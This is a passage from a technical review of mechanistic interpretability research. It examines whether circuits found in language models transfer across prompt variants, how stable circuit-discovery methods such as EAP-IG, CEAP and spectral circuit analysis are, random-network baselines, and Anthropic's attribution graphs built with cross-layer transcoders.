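| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect results on prompts about boxes. The sequence completion circuit transferred every time, so changing the prompts does not always change the circuit.

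The test is lenient because it only penalises circuits that score too low. In Qwen, the circuit for eight boxes passed with a score of 1.98 on two-box prompts, although it exaggerated the model's preference for the right answer almost twofold. The test may be too strict in another respect, because the noise floor accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between circuit searches. A second search could have found a different circuit, and some of the failures may come from that.

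In Qwen, transfer between the first-box and eighth-box circuits worked in only one direction. Each prompt listed eight boxes and asked about one of them. The circuit found on questions about the first box scored between 0.68 and 0.89 on questions about the first seven, but only 0.27 on the eighth. Rai and colleagues describe this as a fall from 0.93, but their full results give the first-box circuit 0.80 on its own prompts. The 0.93 is the eighth-box circuit's score on eighth-box prompts, so it is the right benchmark for the 0.27 but not the score the first-box circuit fell from. The eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on first-box prompts and passed. It may contain everything the model needs for the first box, plus other components, or the two mechanisms may only share some parts.

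Rai and colleagues consider the seven pairs that failed in both directions their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. Three involve the eighth box, and another three come from replacing the names in IOI sentences with labels such as "Person X", which broke transfer in all three models. Some of these failures only slightly exceed the noise floor. In Qwen, the eighth-box circuit scored 0.92 on fourth-box prompts and the fourth-box circuit scored 0.98, a difference of 5.9 percentage points against a floor of 5.3. The failure between names and labels in GPT-2 small is clearer, with shortfalls of 27 and 13 points against a floor of 4.

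### Three ways to find what is in a box

A plausible reason the position of a box would matter is that language models retrieve bound items partly by position. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that models combine three retrieval mechanisms. Suppose a prompt says "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asks who loves pie. The positional mechanism locates "pie" in the second clause and retrieves the name from that clause. The lexical mechanism retrieves the name bound to "pie". The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer straight to the answer, "Ann".

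The pointer is useful because attention only runs backwards. In "The key is in box D", the model processes "key" before it reaches "box D", so nothing stored at "key" can encode which box the key is in. But the model can store a pointer to "key" at "D" and retrieve it when the question mentions box D.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used interchange interventions to separate the three mechanisms. This is a form of activation patching in which each hypothesis predicts a specific new answer. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the residual stream at the last word of the second prompt into the first. The model should then answer "jam" if the copied information means "the second clause", "ale"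 if it means "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it is a pointer to "pie".

With 20 pairs or triples of items in the prompt, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. The pattern appeared in all nine models tested, including the two in which Rai and colleagues studied boxes. A simple model that combined the three mechanisms predicted next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

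If the mix of mechanisms changes along the list, circuits for different positions should differ. That could explain why, in Qwen, circuits failed to transfer in either direction between the eighth box and the third and fourth boxes. It explains less well why, in Llama, they failed to transfer in either direction between the first and eighth boxes, since both ends of the list should rely on position. Rai and colleagues also used shorter lists, and they compared edges and scores without checking which mechanism each circuit contains.

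### Sorting the prompts before tracing

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which groups the prompts before searching for circuits. For each prompt, they score every edge and keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. They then compress each set to 20 numbers, group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm, and search for a circuit in each group.

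This works well when the mechanisms are very different. When the researchers mixed prompts from several tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task. The method also put the two variants in different clusters for all seven pairs whose circuits had failed in both directions. In four of the seven pairs, the new circuits clearly divided the prompts, each covering one variant. Randomly chosen groups showed a division in two of the seven.

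For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also had to give the algorithm the number of variants, because its automatic rule typically chose about ten clusters when there were only two or three variants. A researcher who suspects hidden variety in a new task would not know this number. The clusters are therefore useful as hypotheses to test, as the researchers say.

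### Copying rare and common words

Circuits can also differ when there is no sign that the mechanism does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers grouped words into four bands by how often they appear in Pythia's training data, then drew the words for the prompts from a single band or from a mixture of all four. Three searches for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, tests edges one at a time and discards those whose ablation barely changes the output.

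In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands differed only slightly more than circuits from repeated searches within one band. Edge overlap, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of the two circuits, averaged 0.37 between bands and was 0.39 within one band. Nearly all of the variation therefore occurred without any change in word frequency, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the circuits are specialised.

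Edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. This makes sense if the model has several interchangeable routes for some steps. Each search would keep enough routes to do the task and discard others, so few edges would survive every search even though most searches find the same essential computation.

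The circuits were broadly as accurate on other bands as on their own. In the largest model, they averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others. But circuits for rarer words got 92% right on more common words, while circuits for more common words got only 72% right on rarer ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the difference reversed in four of the five models.

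The paper also reports that edges specific to one band help other bands almost as much as their own. In the largest model, adding these edges to the strict core raised accuracy by 0.76 on the same band and 0.73 on the others. But in every model, the same-band gain matches the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so the test seems to have added all the edges outside the core, including those shared by several bands. The result is good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but weaker evidence about edges found in only one band.

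*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also used interchange interventions. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's target word. It did so at least 94% of the time in models above 70 million parameters, and the success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. These figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was late in every model. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer, in which case the swap would work however the model had computed it. The result shows that the bands store the answer in a compatible form, but it is little evidence about how the model computes that answer.

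A control experiment gives better evidence that the method would have detected a second mechanism. The researchers trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with a cue either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying and ablating MLP layers damaged only the recall, so the two rules relied on different parts. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. These models are tiny and separate the two rules unusually cleanly, so the method might still miss a subtler difference in a normal language model.

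The result also depends on testing individual edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit. Doing this with the strict core in the largest model raised its accuracy by 85 percentage points. Keeping every outgoing edge can therefore make a circuit look complete when most of the necessary edges are missing.

### The same heads with different signals

Even an individual edge can be too coarse, because it includes everything that one component contributes to another. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced a method called ACC++ that separates these contributions and traces a circuit for a single prompt. It starts from the score that a head gives to a pair of words before converting scores into attention weights. If x is the residual stream at the word the head attends from, and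 y is the residual stream at the word it attends to, the score can be written as a sum:

score = σ₁(x · u₁)(v₁ · y) + σ₂(x · u₂)(v₂ · y) + …

The directions u and v and the strengths σ come from the head's weights. Each pair of directions acts as a channel, and the part of an earlier component's output that lies along one channel is a candidate signal. ACC++ removes the most influential signals one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit, and the process repeats for the attention heads that produced them. ACC++ needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt, but it does not trace what caused the output of an MLP layer.

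Franco and colleagues applied this to 3,000 IOI prompts, with 15 wordings and both orders of the two names, and kept only the prompts that the model got right. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two distinct groups according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M they grouped by wording instead, and in Google's Gemma-2 2B neither division was clear.

One of GPT-2's name-mover heads shows the difference between the two groups. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four other heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name-mover uses that mark to find the answer. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, so that mark would not help, and the name-mover relies on more general cues about parallel structure. These descriptions are tentative because another language model wrote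 them. In a larger automated check, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted their strongest examples better than random text, compared with 31% in Gemma.

Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced it in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used many of the same components in every language. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, so some signals were common to all four languages and others were specific to one. Circuits for more closely related languages were more alike, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and a measure of the languages' common ancestry. With only six pairs of languages, this result is suggestive at best.

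Rai and colleagues tested transfer between the same two name orders in GPT-2 small. With exact patching of each edge, the circuit for sentences that mention the subject first scored 0.93 on sentences with the other order, slightly above the 0.87 of those sentences' own circuit. In the reverse direction, the transferred circuit scored 0.54, compared with 0.94 for the subject-first sentences' own circuit. One circuit can therefore cover both orders even though the name-mover receives different signals in each, because a circuit made of whole components keeps all the signals on its edges and can include both methods.

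### When different edges mean different mechanisms

Edge overlap is a poor measure of whether two circuits use the same mechanism. In the experiments by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions. Even circuits found from two halves of the same set of prompts had an overlap of 0.58. The copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B overlapped less than any of these groups and still mostly transferred.

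Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative than comparing their edges. If each circuit explains the model's behavior well on its own prompts but clearly fails on the other's, the model probably uses different mechanisms. If only one circuit transfers, the result is ambiguous, because that circuit may simply be larger. If both transfer, their different edges are no longer evidence of different mechanisms. This doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same, however, because a large circuit can contain two mechanisms and a single edge can carry several signals.

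This also explains why the two main studies reach different conclusions. Changing word frequency doesn't change the copying rule, and any clue to the answer is equally available in every frequency band. But asking about a different box, or replacing names with letters, can change which clues are useful. The studies agree where their tasks are most alike. Sequence completion is also a copying task, and its circuits transferred in all nine pairs.

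An interchange intervention can show which mechanism a model is using if the competing mechanisms would produce different answers and the swap happens before the model has retrieved an answer. The experiment with Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim meets both conditions. To design such a test, however, researchers first need a good idea of the possible mechanisms.

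## Random networks and repeated runs: testing the discovery methods

A circuit search keeps the highest-scoring edges however low their scores are, so it returns a circuit even if the model has no compact mechanism to find. The result is informative only if the same search does worse on a network without such a mechanism and returns a similar circuit when run again.

### The dead-salmon argument

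In a well-known neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and used the standard analysis of the time to find brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The apparent response came from misapplied statistics.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI interpretability has the same problem, because many of its methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their own experiments use probes, small classifiers trained to read a property of a text from a model's internal activity. They trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, both on BERT, an early language model from Google, and on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing, but none did significantly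 better than probes on the random copies. Even a random network passes on some information about which words are in the text, and a probe can use it.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a similar result for sparse autoencoders. In many settings, features learned from randomly initialised Pythia models scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those from trained models. An easily labelled feature in a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to use the concept in its label.

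There is much less evidence about circuits themselves. The argument relies mainly on the findings that several different circuits can pass the same tests and that models can compensate for removed parts, as the backup name-movers do in GPT-2 small. Neither finding involves a random language model. The closest result is from an earlier paper, in which some of the same researchers found several valid explanations in tiny random networks that happened to compute a logical function. But those networks did compute the function, so a circuit found in one is not a false positive like the salmon's apparent emotions.

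### Explanations as estimates

As a remedy, Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which explanations they allow, and how they measure mistakes. The best explanation is the one with the lowest expected error:

expected error = average, over the questions, of the difference between the model's answer and the explanation's answer

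Faithfulness tests already fit this scheme, with circuits as the allowed explanations.

Researchers would then compare the explanation with ones that the same method produces for randomised networks:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of randomised networks)

If none of 20 randomised networks does as well as the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applies this test only to probes. For circuits, randomising every weight would often be a poor comparison. A random network cannot do IOI, so its logit difference would hardly depend on the names, and the formula for task faithfulness would divide by a number close to zero. The paper also suggests partly trained models and controls that preserve the model's ability to do the task, which would be more useful.

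More statistics will not help if the tests give the same result for every candidate circuit. The paper illustrates this with a model that copies an input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. When the nodes outside the circuit are ablated to zero, A alone reproduces the output perfectly, as do B alone and both together. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't identify the right one, because A alone and B alone are equally small. If a researcher instead sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B would output 0, which rules it out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, leaving the circuit with both nodes.

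### Many circuits in one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of ambiguity in networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that made no mistakes. On average, they found about 536 ways to describe each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activity.

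They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms scored perfectly, and together they had 159 possible placements in the network. A perfect score on an interchange intervention therefore does not prove that a mechanism is unique either.

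The ambiguity grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers counted only the sparser circuits. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. Adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, so many of the 85 may share the same core. XOR also has only four input combinations, so a wrong circuit has few chances to make a mistake. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of interpretations fell as they added gates, up to about four. Language models use the same components for far more tasks, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to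 check whether the ambiguity disappears.

Any circuit that predicts the output well is enough if the goal is only prediction, but disabling a behaviour requires knowing about every route that produces it.

### Running the same search again

Language models are too large for exhaustive search, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using EAP-IG on IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than (completing a date range with a later year). For each task and model, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement, so some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all.

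The average edge overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56. The researchers tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The table covers two of their three models. Results for the third, an instruction-tuned version of Llama, were similar to those for the base version. Disagreement is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model gave different answers. The number of edges comes from a single search with the default settings.

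| Model and task | Edge overlap | Disagreement | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 8% | 1 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 11% | 20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, agreement | 0.66 | 80% | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 21% | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IOI | 0.39 | 66% | 7 |

We can learn little about good circuits from several of these results. The perfectly stable circuit has only one edge. Llama's IOI circuits have about seven edges and disagree with the model on two thirds of prompts, so they would fail an ordinary faithfulness test however stable they were. GPT-2's IOI circuits, the most informative case, are fairly stable. For scale, two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges have an overlap of 0.67.

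The average overlap rose to 0.79 when the researchers generated new datasets instead of resampling the old ones. This is surprising because new prompts should vary at least as much as repeated draws from the same set. In Llama, disagreement on IOI also fell from 66% to 15%, so the datasets probably differed in some other way, such as their size. Therefore, 0.56 is not a general estimate of how much EAP-IG circuits vary.

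Méloux and colleagues also measured how much the edge scores behind these circuits vary across prompts. When they patched each edge exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of its effect was often about half the mean. With the cruder EAP, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over many prompts removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves an uncertainty of about 10%. That hardly affects the strongest edges, but it can easily reorder edges with similar scores near the cutoff.

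Changing the settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama, two versions of the method produced greater-than circuits with 28 and 10 edges that shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Yet both circuits disagreed with the model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. On IOI, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared edge, but again both circuits were poor.

The circuits from different searches did overlap. The 330 greater-than circuits found in GPT-2 small with many different settings included only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Seven of those edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and about half of the 464 appeared in at least 10%. This looks more like a small, reliable core plus edges that vary from circuit to circuit than like random selection.

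### Reducing the variation

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the way EAP-IG calculates its scores. Multiplying the average slope by the total change in a node's output gives every slope the same weight, even if the output barely moved during one step and moved a lot during another. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change that happened in that step:

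CEAP score = g₁ × (change in step 1) + g₂ × (change in step 2) + …

In the earlier example, a quantity stops affecting performance once it reaches 1. If it rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the blend and from 1 to 3 in the second, the slope is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope, 0.5, by the total change, 3, and gets 1.5. CEAP gets 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1, which is the true effect.

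Wu and colleagues tested CEAP and EAP-IG on four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were similarly faithful. The researchers attribute the variation that remains when prompts are reworded to real differences in how the model handles them.

They also defend circuits that match a model on average but score very badly on a few prompts. Suppose switching from the corrupted prompt to the clean one raises the probability of the right answer by 0.01 in the full model and 0.21 in the circuit. Faithfulness, the ratio of the two increases, is then 21, though they differ by only 0.2. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the most extreme scores usually came from prompts where the full model's response was close to zero. Reporting the absolute difference alongside the ratio would expose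 such cases. Near-zero responses explain less of the spread that Miller and colleagues found in the IOI circuit, because GPT-2 small usually has a strong preference on that task.

### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a faithfulness score depends partly on the researchers' choices. They list six: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what value to substitute; at which token positions to substitute it; whether to destroy the original signal or restore it; and whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices.

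A researcher can test a circuit by running the clean prompt and corrupting everything outside the circuit, or by running the corrupted prompt and restoring the circuit's clean activity. In the first test, the information that distinguishes the two prompts can reach the output only through the circuit. In the second, the restored parts also send that information to parts outside the circuit, which can pass it on. An incomplete circuit can therefore score well on the second test and fail the first.

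Ablating nodes instead of edges can similarly hide gaps in a circuit, as Variengien's stricter test of the IOI circuit showed. Results also depend on the value that replaces an ablated activation. When Méloux and colleagues switched from an overall average to a separate average for each token position, disagreement between the greater-than circuit and the instruction-tuned Llama rose from 19% to 41%. The search also used the new values, so the increase reflects changes in both the circuit and the test.

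### Which methods do best on the benchmark

In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG was the best method on average for locating circuits and that mask optimisation was also among the best. Mask optimisation gives each edge an adjustable weight and trains those weights until a small set of edges reproduces the model's output.

The benchmark measures faithfulness rather than stability, so a method can score well and still return different edges on each run. But Arad and colleagues found that discarding edges with unstable contributions was one of the most effective strategies in the later competition, which suggests that making circuits more stable can also make them more faithful.

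The benchmark's second track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular intermediate result. Mueller and colleagues found that a supervised method did best on this track and that features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons. Entrants later made large gains with non-linear methods. Those gains are harder to interpret because, as Méloux and colleagues point out, a flexible enough mapping can score well even when the network does not implement the proposed algorithm.

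### Finding circuits without corrupted prompts

The choice of corrupted prompt can change the circuit a method finds. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid this choice with spectral circuit analysis (SCA), which uses several wordings of the same example instead. They wrote 100 examples per task in five ways each. For each wording, they calculated how the loss would change with each of the model's weights, then averaged the results over the example's five wordings. The averaging should mostly cancel out whatever depends on the wording.

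They then grouped the weights by layer, separating attention from MLPs, and used singular value decomposition to find the few directions that accounted for 95% of the variation across examples in each group. An attention head scores highly if it contributes a lot to those directions and the gradients in its group point the same way across examples. The method ranks heads and MLP weight matrices but does not identify edges between them.

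In GPT-2 small, SCA's ten top-ranked heads for IOI were all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. Ten heads chosen at random would include about two of those 26. EAP-IG did equally well, so SCA's advantage is that it needs no corrupted prompts to find the heads. On the six tasks in the main comparison, SCA's rankings were about as good as those from the EAP methods or better.

Zhang and colleagues also compared twelve tasks to find heads that mattered mainly for one task. They found seven such heads for IOI, six of which were in the known circuit, including S-inhibition heads, name-movers and a backup name-mover. When they restricted the residual stream to directions associated with the IOI heads, the logit difference rose by 0.67 on IOI and did not rise noticeably on any other task. Using a random set of 22 heads and MLP matrices instead lowered it on eleven of the twelve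 tasks. They also compared each set with random sets of the same size, which answers the dead-salmon objection more directly than matching a published list does.

For Pythia-160M, the paper reports rankings comparable to or better than those of the EAP methods, but it shows a match with known IOI heads only for GPT-2 small. The circuit that Tigges and colleagues traced by hand in Pythia-160M could be used for a similar check. The main experiments measure how good the rankings are rather than how much they change with a new set of examples, so they don't yet establish the consistency that the method is meant to provide.

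### What a circuit claim should show first

Before asking whether a circuit carries over to another model, researchers should be able to show several things in the original one:

- The circuit reproduces the behaviour on prompts that played no part in the search, and under more than one reasonable form of ablation.
- Residual performance is low, so no route outside the circuit is enough by itself.
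- The circuit does better than random sets of the same size from the same layers, the kind of control that Xu used.
- New searches, with fresh prompts and slightly different settings, return mostly the same parts. If they don't, the different circuits should at least work on each other's prompts.

Repeated searches also provide the baseline for comparing circuits between models. If two searches of the same model find circuits with an overlap of 0.4, an overlap of 0.4 between that model's circuit and the circuit found in a fine-tuned copy is no evidence that fine-tuning changed the circuit.

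## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small model

Most of the circuits discussed so far have whole attention heads and MLP layers as their nodes, and they describe how a model does a task on average over many prompts. An attribution graph's nodes are mostly features, which are finer-grained than heads or layers, and the graph covers only the computation behind one word on one prompt.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the best-known version of the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed it on 18L, a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

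Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", 18L outputs "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the acronym and presumably builds it from the words.

### A sparse stand-in for the MLP layers

MLP layers are the main obstacle to tracing features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, note that a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, and tracing the feature's causes back through an MLP layer means accounting for all of them. To avoid this, they explored transcoders. A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, but it uses a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can then trace effects from feature to feature without going through the neurons.

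A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activity of the features in that layer is:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

E(ℓ) is a matrix of learned weights with one row per feature, and each row is the direction in the residual stream that the feature detects. JumpReLU sets a feature's activity to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up the contributions of all features in that layer and earlier ones:

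ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here D(k→ℓ) holds what the features of layer k write to layer ℓ. A per-layer transcoder has only the last term.

Training minimises the sum of two quantities. If y(ℓ) is the real MLP output, they are:

reconstruction error = sum over layers of |y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)|²

sparsity penalty = λ × sum over features of tanh(c × size of the feature's output weights × its activity)

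The researchers choose the constants λ and c. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features and hardly increases when an already active feature becomes stronger.

The largest transcoder for 18L had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with 235 active.

### From a replacement model to a local one

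The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the MLP layers. Its attention heads work as usual, but every MLP output is an estimate. An error in an early layer changes the input to all later layers, so errors can build up.

Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the largest transcoder for 18L, this model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts where 18L predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easiest predictions. The match rate on ordinary text is therefore probably higher, but the test does not cover cases where 18L was wrong.

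A replacement model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original's answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a local replacement model for each prompt. They ran the original model once, recorded its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream before each layer, and held both fixed in the local model. They also added an error term at every layer and token position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate.

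The local model reproduces the original model's output exactly because the error terms fill any gap the transcoder leaves, however large. The match is therefore no evidence that the transcoder is good. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the same construction and notes that the match holds only for the input that supplied the error terms.

### Edges

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. It has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The weight of the edge from a source s to a target t is:

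edge weight = (activity of s) × (effect on t's input per unit of s's activity)

The second factor comes from the weights of the model and the transcoder. It adds up every direct route from what s writes to the direction that t detects. Some routes stay at one token position, and others pass through attention heads to a later position. Routes through another feature are left out because that feature has its own edges.

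Suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has an activity of 3, and each unit of activity adds 0.4 to the input of a feature that promotes answers starting with D. The weight of the edge between them is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the other edges into the second feature add up to 0.3, its total input is 1.5. The second feature is active if this total is above its threshold.

The main advantage of the local replacement model is that the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, because the only non-linear step left is each feature's own threshold. By contrast, EAP and EAP-IG only estimate how much an edge matters. As with other methods that fix the attention patterns, the graph can't explain where heads attend.

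Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. They show that something outside the transcoder's features affected the result, but not what it was or what caused it.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edge weights and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. Each edge then represents a share of its target's input. The influence of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the output is the sum over all paths that connect them. If A is the matrix of shares, a single calculation gives the influence of every node on every other:

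B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The A term covers direct edges, A² covers two-step paths, and so on. With the default settings, pruning keeps the most influential nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500.

A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features by hand. On the acronym prompt, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's first letter, D, matters, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped them into one unit, called a supernode. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed.

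The simplified graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features that promote its first letter in the correct position of the answer. These in turn activate features that raise the logit of the whole answer, "DAG". Other features represent being inside an acronym and the "N" already in the prompt. "National" has little influence in the graph, possibly because it mostly affects attention patterns.

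The diagram shows part of the pruned graph, which is in turn part of the full graph. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting. Their coverage scores apply to the graphs before the diagrams are drawn from them.

### Scoring a graph

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and reaches the output only through features. The rest starts at error nodes. The graph completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from anything other than error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

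Suppose the output draws 0.6 of its input from one feature and 0.4 from an error node. The feature draws 0.7 of its input from tokens and 0.3 from another error node. Only one path runs from the tokens to the output, so:

replacement score = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.6, its influence on the output:

graph completeness score = (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.6) = 1.02 / 1.6 ≈ 0.64

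The replacement score is lower because errors compound along a path. If features account for 80% of the input at every step, the completeness score is 0.8 however long the path is, but the replacement score is 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four.

This largely explains why cross-layer transcoders score better than per-layer ones. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone", the cross-layer and per-layer graphs had similar completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Compounding 0.78 over four steps gives 0.37, while compounding 0.80 over two steps gives 0.64. On another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured average path lengths of 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer one. The cross-layer transcoder seems to gain most of its advantage by needing fewer steps, rather than by explaining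 more at each step.

Both scores ignore whether an edge raises or lowers its target. An output that receives +6 from a feature and −4 from an error node gets the same shares as one that receives +6 and +4, although the unexplained part cancels most of the explained part in the first case and adds to it in the second. A replacement score of 0.42 also doesn't mean that the model would keep 42% of its performance without the error terms, so the score isn't comparable with task faithfulness.

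Pruning lowers both scores because the influence of every removed feature counts as error. The table shows the trade-off for one graph, from a prompt about the acronym of a fictional "International Advanced Security Group".

| Share of influence that pruning aims to keep | Nodes left | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
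| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 55 nodes is small enough to read, but on average almost a third of the input to its important nodes comes from errors or pruned features. Each of these scores, like those for the "telephone" prompt, describes a single graph, not an average over many graphs.

### How often the graphs are useful

Reconstruction error is the size of the transcoder's mistakes relative to the MLP outputs, averaged over many texts. It was about 11.5% for the largest 18L transcoder and 21.7% for the largest Haiku transcoder. So the method left more unexplained in Haiku, the more capable model, even though its transcoder had three times as many features.

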